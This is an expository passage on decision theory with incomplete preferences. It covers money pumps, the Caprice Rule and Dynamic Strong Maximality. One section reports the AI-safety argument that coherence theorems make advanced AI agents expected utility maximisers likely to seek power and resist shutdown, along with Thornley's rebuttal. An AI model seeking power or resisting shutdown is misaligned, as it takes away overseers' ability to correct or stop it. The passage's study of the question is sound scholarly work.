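Suppose the student always chooses music in such decisions, and knows this. If they decline in spring, they will join the orchestra, which is no worse than A. Precaution still requires them to sign.

Gustafsson accepts this consequence. None of his premises is about what the agent believes about its later choice, so he thinks they are just as plausible when the agent is certain of that choice. He suspects that the consequence seems strange because people confuse it with the claim that an agent certain of following a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to break it. That claim would block the argument, but it conflicts with separability.

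But the objection doesn't need that claim. The student may be rationally free to take A- in autumn and still have excellent evidence that they won't. If they then take it, the Irrationality of Single Sourings counts the sequence as irrational. It isn't clear that it should, since they declined A because of a well-founded prediction and later took something they regarded as no worse than the alternative. We could limit the principle to agents without such a prediction. It would then still cover a student who tosses coins, but it wouldn't yield precaution for a student who can predict their own choices. This second student is the agent Rabinowicz described, except that their confidence is now well founded.

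Even an agent that can't predict its choice may not prefer caution. Let *q* be the probability that the student takes A- in autumn. If love counts 0.4, the expected total is 4 + 1.4*q* for declining and 6 for signing. If love counts 0.6, it is 6 − 2.4*q* for declining and 4 for signing. The student therefore prefers signing only if *q* is at least 5/6. For any lower probability, they have a gap between signing and declining. Yet precaution requires them to sign even if *q* is one in a million, as long as taking A- in autumn wouldn't be irrational.

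The appeal to a downside without an upside is most persuasive when B is exactly as good as A, because moving on can then at best match A and may fall short of it. It is less persuasive when there is a gap between A and B, since they are then not equally good. After arguing for completeness, Gustafsson turns to transitivity and uses another rule, *dominance backward induction*. Under this rule, choosing an option is irrational only if every outcome of the alternative is at least as good as every outcome of the chosen option, and some outcome of the alternative is better than some outcome of the chosen option. He notes that the two rules are equivalent for agents with complete preferences.

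The two rules differ for agents with preferential gaps. Signing leads to A, which is not at least as good as B, so dominance backward induction permits the student to decline. It also permits the accountant to refuse all four offers and keep A, although it doesn't rule out paying a fee. So someone who finds precaution plausible because it resembles a familiar rule for complete preferences could accept dominance backward induction instead, and the Precaution Money Pump would no longer be forcing. Gustafsson's derivation of Minimal Unidimensional Precaution doesn't rely on that resemblance, but it requires the Irrationality of Single Sourings to apply even to agents that can predict their own choices.

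### Gaps that absorb losses on one side only

The Precaution Money Pump requires worse versions of both careers, and the accountant must have gaps between A-- and B and between B- and A. Gustafsson justifies this by saying that a gap involves some kind of perplexity about how two options compare. If the perplexity is great enough for the gap to remain when one option is made slightly worse, he thinks the gap should also remain when the other is made slightly worse instead.

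In the love-and-money model, a gap always survives a small enough loss to either career, because each career is strictly ahead on some weighting and keeps that lead. But another agent might, like an accountant who overlooks small differences in salary but considers any flaw in an orchestra decisive, prefer A to B-. At the final offer they would keep A. They could then accept or refuse B, and either way they would have nothing to fear from refusing the fees. Paying a fee would leave them with less than A and couldn't be better than B, so precaution would now require them to refuse both fees.

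Gustafsson considers a different exception, in which someone may be unable to compare existing with never existing. It is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. He excludes such cases by restricting the theory to outcomes that an agent could face in some decision, but this restriction doesn't show that an agent with lopsided gaps between ordinary options is irrational.

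### Why missing a better option isn't enough

Gustafsson rejects the simpler view that an agent is irrational whenever it ends up with a dominated option, because that view would also count against people with ordinary preferences. It would make the student with A- irrational just because they could have had A, with no need to discuss exploiters or precaution.

His example is an endless series of offers. An agent starts with A and can trade it for A+, which is A with a little more money, then trade A+ for A++, and so on forever. It can stop at any time and keep what it has. If it never stops, it has to give back everything it gained and pay extra, which leaves it with A-. An agent that stops after a hundred trades would have had more money if it had stopped after a hundred and one. So anyone who prefers more money to less will end up with a dominated option, whatever they do.

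Gustafsson argues that this agent is still not exploitable. If rationality required it to accept every trade, it would foresee at the start that accepting the first trade leads to A-, while refusing leaves it with A. It would then have to refuse the first trade, so rationality can't require it to accept them all. To show that rationality doesn't permit accepting them all either, he adds a rule against any option that might lead to something worse than every outcome of the alternative.

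He also considers a version in which the agent can pay a small fee at the beginning to avoid the series. He tentatively advises refusing both the fee and the first trade, and walking away with A. He argues that any later stopping point would be arbitrary, so the agent wouldn't find the reason for stopping there compelling when the time came. He accepts that this means turning down free money. He thinks it is a sign of irrationality to pay for what you could have kept for free, but not to forgo a sure gain.

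### When there is no exploiter

Nobody exploits the student who ends up with A-, or Abraham when he turns back at the foot of the mountain. If exploitation is what makes a loss irrational, it isn't clear that either has acted irrationally. Gustafsson can say that they have only by appealing to the Irrationality of Single Sourings. The example of the endless trades doesn't count against this principle, because the principle applies only when the agent has two choices to make. But the principle needs a separate argument, because the idea that one shouldn't give away money for nothing doesn't support it.

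Neither principle covers the single-sweetening case. A student who signs for A when late recruits get A+ has missed a gain, but they haven't paid for anything or turned down A and ended up with A-. Of Gustafsson's rules, only precautionary backward induction counts against signing.

The accountant's initial payment in the Precaution Money Pump is a clear case of exploitation, but the argument that they must make it also depends on the Irrationality of Single Sourings, a principle about missing a better option. When the recruiter offers B, the accountant must accept to avoid ending up with B-. However, refusing B and then taking B- would not be paying for something they already had, because they had A and don't consider B- worse than A. The Principle of Unexploitability therefore gives them no reason to accept B. If they were free to refuse it, they could still end up with A, and precautionary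 backward induction would require them to refuse both fees.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses Gustafsson's argument that exploiting an agent with cyclic preferences only reveals a defect already in those preferences. According to the argument, an agent with such preferences over three options will prefer something else to whatever it takes, even if it chooses only once from all three. Levy objects that preferences between pairs needn't determine what the agent prefers when it has all three options.

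Whatever one thinks of that dispute, preferential gaps cause no comparable trouble in a single choice, because the student can always take a permissible option. The case against gaps therefore has to come from what happens over several choices. Levy also quotes David Lewis, who argues that a bettor open to a sure loss holds contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. The student's two moves do seem to conflict if each reflects an exact weight on love, since no single weight supports both. But the student has no exact weight and could choose without adopting one.

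We could condemn the student's loss without condemning everyone who faces endless trades by saying that it is irrational to end up with a dominated option when some available plan leads to an undominated one. No plan does so in the endless series, so nobody would be at fault there. In a finite tree with certain outcomes, such a plan always exists unless the agent's strict preferences form a cycle. But this principle wouldn't show that gaps are irrational, because the student can satisfy it by signing in spring, or by declining and joining the orchestra, and the accountant can satisfy it by refusing all four offers.

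## Keeping what one has, and the Caprice Rule

Maximality allows the music student to end up with a dominated option, though it never requires this. An agent with preferential gaps therefore needs a further rule for choosing among permissible options. The simplest is to keep what it has until it can get something it strictly prefers.

### Trading only for something better

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa. The agent isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would make either trade for free. Wentworth interprets its missing preference as a wish to keep whatever it already has, and compares the agent to a committee of two members who must both agree to any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings,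 but each would veto trading their preferred topping for the other.

Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycle. In the love-and-money model two members are enough, one who gives love a weight of 0.4 and one who gives it 0.6. He wants such a model mainly because the choices of some systems depend on their history. A financial market's behavior, for example, depends on how wealth has come to be distributed among its traders. In general, then, no single utility function describes the market, even though it doesn't waste money.

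Suppose the student already has the accountancy job A and can leave it for music. In the single-souring case, where they could later return only at a lower salary, a student who trades only for something they strictly prefer stays in A, because they don't strictly prefer music. The same rule prevents the long drift between the two professions, since the agent never leaves (0, 10). It also blocks Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, because the accountant refuses all four offers and stays on full pay.

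The rule fails in the single-sweetening case. The student keeps A because they don't strictly prefer music to it, so they never get the chance to return at the higher salary, A+. They always end up with the dominated option, whereas a student who tossed a coin at each step would end up with it only half the time.

Looking ahead may not help either. The student can foresee that, once in the orchestra, they would apply the same rule and refuse to leave it for A+. If they left A, they would therefore end up with B, which they don't strictly prefer to A, so they stay.

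The loss can be large. In a reversed version of the long drift, the agent's score goes up by one each time it returns to a profession. It starts in accountancy at (0, 10), and the offers are (10, 0), (0, 11), (11, 0) and so on, up to (0, 20) and (20, 0). An agent that trades only for something better refuses the first offer. If refusing ends the series, it stays at (0, 10) when it could have had twice as much money.

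Wentworth and David Lorell give an everyday version in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), in which the two of them choose a pizza together. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but to get pepperoni they would have to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth vetoes the first trade and Lorell vetoes the second, so they are stuck with mushroom. They propose a contract to give up some of these vetoes, which raises the question of whether an agent would gain by completing its preferences.

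It is also sometimes unclear what the agent "has". A student with no job yet, who must choose in spring whether to sign with a firm, has nothing to keep. Under the rule, they should sign if we treat the firm's offer as the starting point but decline if we treat declining as the starting point, even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

### Breaking every tie by one ranking

Another remedy is to settle all the gaps in one's preferences in advance. Suppose the student decides to choose as if love had a weight of 0.45 whenever they have no preference. The orchestra then scores 4.5, and the three accountancy jobs score 4.95 for A-, 5.5 for A and 6.05 for A+. The student therefore signs in spring if late recruits earn less, but declines and takes A+ in autumn if late recruits earn more.

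The agent's tie-breaking has to follow a *completion*, a complete preference ordering that keeps all the agent's strict preferences and fills its gaps. An agent that takes the best available outcome according to a completion can't end up with a dominated option, because the completion would rank the better outcome higher. Breaking ties in just any regular way isn't enough. A student who always switches professions has a rule for every tie, but would decline accountancy in spring and return to it in autumn, ending up with A- every time.

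The drawback is that the gaps no longer affect what the agent does. Without a tie-breaking rule, the student has no preference between the orchestra and accountancy for any money score above 6⅔ and below 15. With a fixed weight of 0.45, they take the orchestra if accountancy's money score is 8.1 and accountancy if it is 8.2. The student might still insist that they have no preference, but an observer who saw only their choices could not tell that their preferences were incomplete.

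In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) makes this complaint about a parallel rule for beliefs. Some philosophers think that vague evidence can justify a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 80%, instead of an exact one. The rule would have people with this range bet as if the probability were its midpoint, 45%. They would then pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is odd for it to justify a price of exactly $45. Similarly, someone who thinks no exact exchange rate between love and money is correct has little reason to adopt one for all their choices.

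### Remembering what one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested a less drastic policy in his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*. His policy is that an agent should not choose anything it strictly disprefers to an option it previously turned down.

In the single-souring case, a student with this policy can still sign or decline in spring. If they decline, they have turned down A, so in autumn they won't take A- and will join the orchestra instead. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they have no preference between B and A-. If they toss a coin in spring, they end up with A half the time and B the other half.

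The policy also limits the long drift to a single move. Once the agent has left accountancy at (0, 10) for music at (10, 0), it won't accept accountancy at (0, 9), because it has already turned down accountancy at (0, 10). It would refuse accountancy at (0, 9.99) for the same reason, so the size of the steps makes no difference.

For this to work in larger trees, "turned down" has to cover anything the agent could have reached by choosing differently. Suppose the student must choose between the two summer programmes, a music course that leads to B or A- and an internship that leads to A or B-. Nobody offers them A directly when they choose the music course, but they could have had it through the internship. The policy protects them only if A counts as an option they turned down.

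Looking back at rejected options doesn't help a student who signs too early. In the single-sweetening case, a student who signs for A in spring hasn't yet turned anything down, so the policy allows them to take A and miss A+.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley proposed a fuller version, the *Caprice Rule*, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. An agent following this rule never carries out a sequence of choices whose result it strictly disprefers to that of another available sequence. It may pick any of the remaining sequences, even at random. Thornley states the rule in terms of a set of utility functions, such as the set with one function for each weighting in the love-and-money model. The agent must avoid a result if another available result scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one.

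The rule implies the policy about options already turned down. It also implies that the agent shouldn't settle now for anything it strictly disprefers to an option it will be able to get later. So a student who knows that late recruits will earn more won't sign in spring, and in autumn they can take either B or A+.

| Rule | Late recruits earn less | Late recruits earn more | Long drift from (0, 10) |
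|---|---|---|---|
| Piecemeal choice | A, B or A- | A, B or A+ | may fall to (0, 3) or (3, 0) |
| Trade only for something better | A | A | stays at (0, 10) |
| Always weight love at 0.45 | A | A+ | stays at (0, 10) |
| Avoid anything worse than an option turned down | A or B | A, B or A+ | (0, 10) or (10, 0) |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | B or A+ | (0, 10) or (10, 0) |

The Caprice Rule is the only rule in the table that always avoids the dominated outcome and still leaves the student free to choose either profession. In the reversed drift, an agent who follows it ends up with (0, 20) or (20, 0). It also works for the choice of summer programmes, where Gustafsson's precaution favours neither programme. The student can take the music course and then join the better orchestra, or take the internship and then the better-paid accountancy job.

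In the Precaution Money Pump, only the full salary A and the better orchestra B are undominated, so the Caprice Rule forbids paying either fee. Gustafsson's accountant had to guard against refusing B and then taking the worse orchestra. An accountant who follows the Caprice Rule knows they won't take the worse orchestra, so if they refuse B, they will keep A.

The rule can't guide the agent when every available result is worse than another. In Gustafsson's endless series of improving trades, it forbids everything the agent could do. Thornley's proposal is for cases where at least one result is undominated.

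### Why these rules don't override strict preferences

Thornley's policy is to avoid any option worse than one the agent has already turned down. He argues that this policy never makes an agent take an option it likes less. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers it will receive, and that it can use backward induction to predict its later choices.

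Suppose an agent can take A, or move on to a choice between B and C. The argument is by contradiction.

1. If the agent strictly dispreferred both B and C to A, it would foresee that moving on could lead only to something worse, and would take A. So if it has moved on, it does not strictly disprefer both of them to A.
2. Now suppose the policy makes it choose against a strict preference. For example, it has to reject B because it prefers A to B, and is left with C, although it prefers B to C.
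3. Since it prefers A to B and B to C, by transitivity it prefers A to C.
4. It therefore disprefers both B and C to A, which contradicts the first step.

The argument extends to any finite number of later options. By the first step, at least one of them isn't worse than anything the agent has turned down. If the agent prefers another later option to that one, the policy allows the preferred option too. If something the agent had turned down were better than the preferred option, it would by transitivity also be better than the first one, which contradicts the first step. The agent can keep moving to preferred options until it reaches one to which it prefers no other later option. That option satisfies both maximality and the policy.

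Without transitivity, the policy can conflict with a strict preference. Suppose the student prefers accountancy to teaching, and teaching to research, but has a preferential gap between accountancy and research. They can sign for accountancy in spring, or decline it and choose between teaching and research in autumn. Research isn't worse than accountancy, so they may decline. In autumn the policy rules out teaching, because they turned down accountancy and prefer it to teaching, so they have to choose research even though they prefer teaching to research.

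If the agent lacks advance knowledge, the policy may leave it with no allowed option. Suppose the student declines A because they expect an orchestra place in autumn, but the orchestra closes. The only jobs left are in accountancy at (0, 9) and (0, 8), and both are worse than the one they turned down. The same thing can happen to a student who knows about the two autumn jobs but doesn't think ahead. Thornley replies that these losses don't count against the student's preferences, because we can blame them on ignorance or poor reasoning. He has also extended the Caprice Rule to agents that know only the probabilities of later offers.

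A shorter argument for the Caprice Rule works when the tree is finite and its outcomes are certain. At the start, the agent picks a reachable outcome to which it prefers no other reachable outcome. Later choices only remove possibilities, so the agent can follow its plan to that outcome without ever turning down anything it prefers. This argument requires only that the agent's strict preferences contain no cycle. In the example of accountancy, teaching and research, the Caprice Rule tells the student to sign in spring, because accountancy is the only one of the three that isn't worse than another.

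Thornley contrasts this with using a plan to protect an agent with cyclic preferences, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Suppose Gustafsson's academic, whose preferences over three contracts form a cycle, resolves to refuse all the dean's offers and keep A for free. To follow this plan, they have to turn down C at the last offer, even though they prefer it to A. An agent with gaps uses its plan only to choose between options when it prefers neither.

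This doesn't answer Gustafsson's separability objection that the student has no reason in autumn to care about a job that is no longer available. Thornley has shown that remembering A never requires the student to take something they like less, but not that forgetting it would be irrational.

### Earlier rules for sequences

The name "Caprice" is older than Thornley's rule. Elga cites a 2008 manuscript by Weatherson as a defence of a principle called Caprice, and discusses a version of it alongside a similar 2007 suggestion by Caspar Hare. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Weatherson concluded that all existing extensions of standard decision theory to indeterminate beliefs were incoherent, and proposed a more modest alternative.

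Elga tests such principles with two bets on whether it will rain, offered one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. If their probability for rain ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and the expected value of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Each bet is therefore optional on its own, so someone who considers them separately may refuse both and miss a certain $5. A principle that assesses the whole sequence forbids refusing both, but allows accepting both or only one. Elga nevertheless rejects such principles, because they make the rational response to Bet B depend on a bet that is no longer on offer.

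Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, applies Caprice to a case of indeterminate personal identity. Alpha is about to enter a machine, and there will be no fact of the matter about whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. He can spend $100 on a party, or invest it so that Omega receives thousands. If he invests, a broker will offer him half his money back to cancel the investment, which would pay for a mediocre party. He may choose either option in each decision considered separately. But if he invests and then cancels, he gets a worse party than the $100 would have bought, whether or not Omega is Alpha.

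This is the single-souring case again, with the good party as A, the investment as B and the mediocre party as A-. Williams concludes that Caprice has to apply to whole sequences, as Weatherson's version does, and compares this with Ruth Chang's 2005 discussion of constraints that link separate choices between options on a par.

No one can realistically plan every choice they might ever face, so Williams also describes a way to follow the rule one step at a time. The agent keeps a list of all the acceptable ways of making its attitudes precise. Whenever it acts, it crosses out those that didn't support the action, and it then chooses only what some remaining entry supports. In the love-and-money model, a student who declines accountancy for music crosses out every weight on love below 0.5. All the remaining weights favour B over A-, so the student joins the orchestra.

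Weatherson's rule, as Williams describes it, is stricter than Thornley's. It requires a sequence to come out best on at least one acceptable way of making the agent's attitudes precise, while Thornley's requires only that no single alternative beats the sequence on all of them. Suppose the student can also manage an orchestra's finances, a career with scores (4.5, 4.5), which totals 4.5 on every weighting. Accountancy scores 4 when love counts 0.6, and music scores 4 when love counts 0.4, so neither is strictly preferable to the orchestra job, and Thornley's rule allows it. Weatherson's rule forbids it because on every weighting either accountancy or music scores at least 5.

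Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, also starts from the set of all coherent completions of an agent's preferences. He uses this set to refine prospectism, Hare's rule for choosing between gambles with incomplete preferences, so that the rule withstands a money pump that Martin Peterson published in 2015.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley wanted a defence of incomplete preferences because of an argument about AI. For years, writers on AI safety had claimed that certain *coherence theorems* show that an agent is liable to pursue a strategy worse than another available one unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. They inferred that sufficiently advanced AI agents would be expected utility maximisers, and many added that such agents would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

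Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and argued that none of them establishes the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness and the theory's other three axioms. Neither this theorem nor the similar ones of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey are about losses. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

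A money-pump argument might justify assuming completeness, but Thornley thinks his policy blocks that argument. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences either.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he could easily supply what was missing. If an agent's preferences formed a cycle, he would charge it a penny for each trade around the cycle. If it had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him extract money, since the agent wouldn't object. Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would object to any swap that left it with something worse than it had turned down. Yudkowsky's method works on agents that consider each choice separately, but an agent can have a gap in its preferences without being willing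 to swap whenever it has no preference.

Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but doesn't pursue dominated strategies. Without such an example, he suggested, you might as well point out that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He gave the example of an agent, as powerful as you like, that prefers A to A- and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. This example describes the agent's preferences but doesn't explain how anyone would build the agent or what it would be good at.

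Another critic accepted most of Thornley's points about the mathematics but rejected his headline claim. The critic argued that every theorem has assumptions and an English summary needn't list them all. On this view, "agents with complete, transitive preferences must maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies" describes a legitimate coherence theorem. Thornley agreed that this theorem exists, but maintained that authors had asserted it without those conditions and that completeness is too doubtful an assumption to leave unstated. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether people had been making a serious mistake.

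A further objection was that Thornley had only replaced one assumption with several, since his agent doesn't need complete preferences but does need advance knowledge, backward induction and a policy that it sticks to. The critic also thought that an agent with a single gap in its preferences would be almost the same as an expected utility maximiser. Thornley conceded both points, but replied that an agent could have any number of gaps, and that one with many might behave very differently. It is hard to say how differently, because an agent that follows such policies acts to some extent as if it were filling its gaps over time, as Thornley (2024) acknowledges in *The Shutdown Problem*.

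Thornley also accepted that if people build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding agents well, they may well get something close to an expected utility maximiser. He was arguing against the narrower claim that an agent with incomplete preferences would have to complete them to avoid dominated strategies. The Caprice Rule refutes that claim when the offers are finite and known in advance and the outcomes are certain. The theorems don't settle whether training would produce an agent that follows the rule.

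## Dynamic Strong Maximality and what has been proved about it

The Caprice Rule judges whole sequences of choices, but an agent acts one step at a time. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposed a rule for each step, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), and proved several theorems about when it keeps an agent away from dominated options. Roughly, the agent rejects a plan that is acceptable now if it was unacceptable earlier and another plan was acceptable both times. The theorems assume a condition weaker than transitivity, so they also cover some agents whose preferences aren't transitive.

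### Suzumura consistency

An agent is *Suzumura consistent* if its preferences contain no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. In symbols, if X₁ ≽ X₂, X₂ ≽ X₃ and so on up to Xₙ, then the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. The economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced the condition in 1976.

Suzumura consistency is a stronger condition than having no cycle of strict preferences. Suppose a student prefers accountancy at full salary (A) to accountancy at a lower salary (A-), and is indifferent between music (B) and each of them. The student has only one strict preference, so there is no such cycle. But A- ≽ B, B ≽ A and A ≻ A-, which violates Suzumura consistency. If the student has preferential gaps instead of indifferences, there is no violation, because an agent with a gap between two options doesn't weakly prefer either one.

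Suzumura also proved that preferences have a completion if and only if they are Suzumura consistent. So a Suzumura consistent agent could always fill the gaps in its preferences without reversing any strict preference.

Transitivity requires more, and Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that it can require too much. He imagines a teacher who knows only roughly how good three students are:

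| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better than another at a subject only if the two students' ranges don't overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and no worse at English, so the teacher ranks her above him. Bob and Carol are each better at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may do so but doesn't have to. Suzumura consistency requires only that the teacher not rank Carol above or equal to Ann.

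The example depends on treating Bob and Carol as exactly equal. Since each is better at one subject, the teacher might instead have a gap between them, as the student does between accountancy and music, and the ranking would then be transitive. Petersen's theorems apply either way, because transitive preferences are always Suzumura consistent.

### Strong maximality

Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Maximality permits giving it to Ann or Carol, since nobody ranks above either of them. Bradley objects that Carol ranks equally with Bob, who can't win because Ann is better. He thinks that if an agent is indifferent between two available options, it should find both acceptable or neither. His rule, *strong maximality*, works by elimination:

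1. Remove every option to which the agent strictly prefers another available option.
2. Remove every remaining option that the agent considers exactly as good as one it has removed.
3. Repeat the previous step until there is nothing more to remove.

Any option that remains is acceptable. The teacher removes Bob, then Carol, and gives the prize to Ann. If Bob weren't a candidate, the teacher could give it to either Ann or Carol.

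Bradley considers the objection that this reintroduces transitivity indirectly. He answers that the elimination procedure, unlike his original definition, doesn't group options into classes of equals. But the two versions always permit the same choices, so rewording the rule can't answer the objection. Bob still determines the outcome between Ann and Carol, even though he has no chance of being chosen himself.

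This oddity doesn't affect the student choosing between accountancy and music. Bradley proves that strong maximality and ordinary maximality agree whenever preferences are transitive, as they are in the love-and-money model.

He also proves that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves at least one acceptable option if and only if the agent is Suzumura consistent. The student who is indifferent between B and both accountancy jobs is not Suzumura consistent and is left with no acceptable option. They rule out A- because A is better, then B because it is exactly as good as A-, and finally A because it is exactly as good as B.

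### The two conditions

DSM applies strong maximality to plans and adds a condition about the past. Let Ω(n) be the set of plans available at choice point n, and let SM(Ω(n)) be the strongly maximal ones. We can then write the rule as follows. DSM permits a plan *p* at n if and only if:

- (a) *p* ∈ SM(Ω(n)); and
- (b) there is no plan *q* ∈ SM(Ω(n)) such that, at some earlier choice point m, *q* ∈ SM(Ω(m)) but *p* ∉ SM(Ω(m)).

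When we compare *p* and *q* at the earlier point m, we include the steps that lead from m to n.

In the single-souring case, the student can sign for A in spring or choose between B and A- in autumn:

| Plan | Strongly maximal in spring? | Strongly maximal in autumn? | Permitted by DSM in autumn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign for A | Yes | No longer available | No longer available |
| Decline, then take B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
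| Decline, then take A- | No, because A is better | Yes | No |

In Petersen's wording, condition (b) requires that no other such plan was "previously more choiceworthy". It excludes A- because in spring, when A was available, A- was unacceptable and B was acceptable. "More choiceworthy" can't mean that the student directly preferred the other plan, because they never prefer B to A-.

If late recruits earn more, condition (a) is enough. The student prefers declining in spring and taking A+ in autumn over signing for A, so they decline. In autumn they can take either B or A+, since both were acceptable in spring.

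Condition (b) only narrows down the plans that condition (a) allows, so DSM never requires the agent to take one option when it prefers another that is still available. But DSM lets A influence the autumn choice after A is no longer available, which violates Gustafsson's separability principle.

### What the theorems cover

Petersen's opportunistic agents never accept a sure loss or forgo a sure gain. They are therefore also unexploitable, meaning their preferences never compel them to accept a sure loss.

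Whether an agent is opportunistic depends partly on how it looks ahead. A *naive* agent picks the best whole plan available, takes the next step, and then reconsiders. It doesn't ask whether it will want to carry out the rest of the plan. A *sophisticated* agent uses backward induction to predict its later choices, and considers only plans it would actually carry out. Petersen's main results all assume a finite decision tree and a Suzumura consistent agent:

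| How the agent chooses | Chance events? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead and uses strong maximality | No | Unexploitable, but not always opportunistic |
| Naive, with DSM | No | Can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no other |
| Naive, with DSM | Yes, if their probabilities don't depend on later plans | Keeps accepting the same plans as time passes |
| Sophisticated, with strong maximality alone | No | Not always opportunistic |
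| Sophisticated, with DSM | No | Reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| Sophisticated, with DSM | Yes, even if their probabilities depend on later plans | Keeps accepting the same plans as time passes |

Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, since by definition they never depart from the plan they originally judged best.

### Agents that look one step ahead

A short-sighted agent can't be forced to give up A for A-. Since the agent is Suzumura consistent, its preferences have a completion. If strong maximality leaves it only one acceptable option at some step, that option is the best one available according to the completion. Each forced trade therefore moves the agent up in the completion, so a series of them can't take it from A to A-, which ranks below A.

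This doesn't contradict Gustafsson's argument that the accountant must pay a fee in the Precaution Money Pump. A short-sighted accountant would refuse both fees, since paying either means accepting less for the same job. Gustafsson's accountant pays because they look ahead and follow his rule of precaution.

The short-sighted accountant is unexploitable but not opportunistic, and can still do badly in another way. They may refuse the better orchestra, B, because they don't prefer it to accountancy, and then accept the less satisfying orchestra, B-, because they don't prefer accountancy to it. Nothing compels them to end up with B-, but they could have had B.

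### Why comparing whole plans is enough

A naive agent that uses DSM in a finite tree without chance events never ends up with a dominated option. We can see why by following its choices from the start.

1. At the start there are no earlier choices, so the agent only has to pick a strongly maximal plan. Bradley's theorem guarantees that there is one. Call the outcome of that plan X.
2. As the agent moves towards X, some other outcomes become unavailable. This can't make X unacceptable. If something still available could eliminate X now, it was also available at the start and would have eliminated X then.
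3. Losing options can make another outcome, Y, newly acceptable. In the student's case, A- becomes acceptable once A has gone. But X was acceptable at the start and still is, while Y was not acceptable at the start, so condition (b) excludes Y.

At every step, then, the agent may aim for any outcome that was strongly maximal at the start and is still available, but for no other. It can switch between two such outcomes as often as it likes while both remain available. It can't end up with a dominated option, because it never strictly preferred any available outcome to one of these.

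### When there are chance events

When there are chance events, a plan has to specify what the agent will do after each possible result. Petersen assumes that the agent assigns exact probabilities to events but may compare plans using a set of utility functions, as in the love-and-money model. He also assumes that the agent's preferences between the remaining plans don't change over time. For naive agents, he further assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

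Suppose the student can sign for A in spring, or decline and wait to hear whether the orchestra will keep its funding, which it has a 1/2 probability of doing. If it does, the student can choose between B and A-. If it doesn't, only A- is left. Declining and then taking A- in either event is worse than signing, so DSM excludes this plan. It permits either signing or declining with a plan to join the orchestra if possible.

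If the student declines and the orchestra loses its funding, they end up with A-, which is worse than the job they could have had. DSM can't prevent unlucky outcomes like this one, but declining was not a sure loss, because it could have led to B.

The theorem also doesn't mean that the agent can safely switch between acceptable plans after a chance event. Suppose a fair coin decides which summer programme the student attends. The music course leads to a choice between B and A-, and the internship leads to a choice between A and B-. The student has four plans:

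| After the course | After the internship | Expected total if love counts 0.4 | Expected total if love counts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 5 | 5 |
| B | B- | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| A- | A | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| A- | B- | 4.5 | 4.5 |

DSM excludes the last plan because choosing B after the course and A after the internship is better on every weighting. The other three plans are acceptable, and together they include both choices after each programme. So if the student waits for the coin toss and then picks any choice that belongs to an acceptable plan, neither choice is excluded.

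If the student decides by tossing another fair coin, their expected total is 4.75 on every weighting, when they could have had 5. To avoid this, they have to choose one of the three plans in spring and stick to it. This wasn't necessary without chance events, because any outcome that remained acceptable was as good a target as the original one.

### Why backward induction needs DSM too

Backward induction is straightforward if every choice has a single best option, but an agent with gaps in its preferences may have several acceptable ones. Petersen adopts Wlodek Rabinowicz's solution, which is to *split* the problem. The agent makes a separate version of the problem for each acceptable option it might later take, solves each version, and compares the solutions.

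Splitting is enough to avoid A- in the single-souring case. If the student assumes they will take B in autumn, they may sign or decline in spring. If they assume they will take A-, they should sign. The possible solutions are therefore A and B.

Petersen shows that splitting isn't always enough if the agent uses only strong maximality. For example, a student might prefer accountancy to teaching, and teaching to research, but have a preferential gap between accountancy and research. These preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. The student can take a research post in spring, or decline it and choose between accountancy and teaching in autumn.

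Working backwards, the student predicts that they would choose accountancy in autumn. In spring they therefore choose between research and accountancy, and they may take the research post. But research is dominated, because they could have declined it and become a teacher. The student misses this because backward induction eliminates teaching before they compare it with research.

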